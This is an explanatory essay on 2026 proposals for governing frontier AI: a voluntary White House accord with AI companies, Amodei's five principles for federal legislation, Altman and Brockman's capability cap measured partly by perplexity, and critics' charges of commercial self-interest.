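The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agree in the one-page accord to four layers of control: monitoring their models in training and use, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, hiring an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and making an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

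The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message as "police yourselves". The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, which is a narrower question than whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Larkspur could pass with filters that work as designed but stop only half of all attackers. In the reported terms, the companies also don't promise to pause or to limit what they can justify by citing competitors.

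The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings could produce a common measure of safeguards, which comparisons between developers currently lack, but they could also produce standards that suit the least careful participant. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law.

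According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling this accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord requires an outside evaluator but apparently not employee-like access, so it was an easier promise for OpenAI to keep.

### Amodei's five principles

In his second essay, Amodei turned from voluntary measures to federal legislation. He proposed five principles:

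1. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release, and would publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models and audit developers, and a regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each developer.
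4. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more powerful model to build its successors, initially for about 60 to 90 days.
5. The government would slow the development of the most powerful models, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on new capabilities or by blocking training and release above certain capability thresholds until safeguards had improved. Amodei prefers the thresholds and would let a regulator set them.

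Under mandatory thresholds, Larkspur would no longer decide whether its own safeguards were good enough, and it would know that Marlow faced the same rule. Neither could use the other's carelessness as an excuse unless the regulator allowed it. Both could still cite foreign competitors when asking for an exception, but the regulator would judge the request.

The waiting period is easier to check than a claim about marginal risk because it is defined by dates. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to develop and depends entirely on help from the one before. A 60-day wait would cut the number of generations in a year from three to two. The effect would be smaller in practice because Larkspur would keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with exceptions for safety, security and compliance work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic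 itself decides which research counts as safety work.

In his review of the principles, Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop a reluctant company from gaming them. He takes Anthropic's separate framework for California's law as a sign that companies will write one document for the regulator and use another for real decisions. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. Licensed auditors would answer part of that question, but the problem from Gujarat would return if developers could choose among them.

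### OpenAI's cap on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal, *Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future*. They want flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. A developer would have to prove it could manage the risks of one level before moving to the next, starting with whether people can monitor and understand what a model is doing. The levels would resemble the capability thresholds in existing frameworks, but the whole industry would share them.

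Altman and Brockman would measure a model's intelligence partly by its perplexity, or how well it predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about eight, and a lower number is better. The measure is precise, but it depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into pieces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently. Perplexity also measures general ability rather than danger. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they help with a biological weapon if, for example, one developer removed the relevant papers from its training data.

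According to UA.News, the proposal doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is therefore open to the same objections as the developers' own frameworks. If several companies enforced a common limit among themselves, they could also face the antitrust problem that legislation would avoid.

### Suspicions of commercial motives

Many critics suspect the companies proposing these limits of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in the lead has reason to favor a rule that keeps everyone in their current positions. Karpf objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself, whatever its motives.

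David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had gone further in 2025 and accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to hurt competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders sincerely believed in the dangers. Critics found new support in October 2026, after the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the bill, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

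Some of Amodei's later proposals don't fit the accusation well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking favourable rules would normally want the opposite. Other proposals could still help Anthropic. If embedded evaluators and licensed audits cost every developer $20 million a year, this would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. A law could reduce the burden on smaller developers by applying only to those with the most powerful models or by charging developers in proportion to their size.

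Mowshowitz's criticism comes from the opposite direction. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, and that the company speeds up the race by trying to stay at the front. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build the technology first wouldn't apply if those states stopped too.
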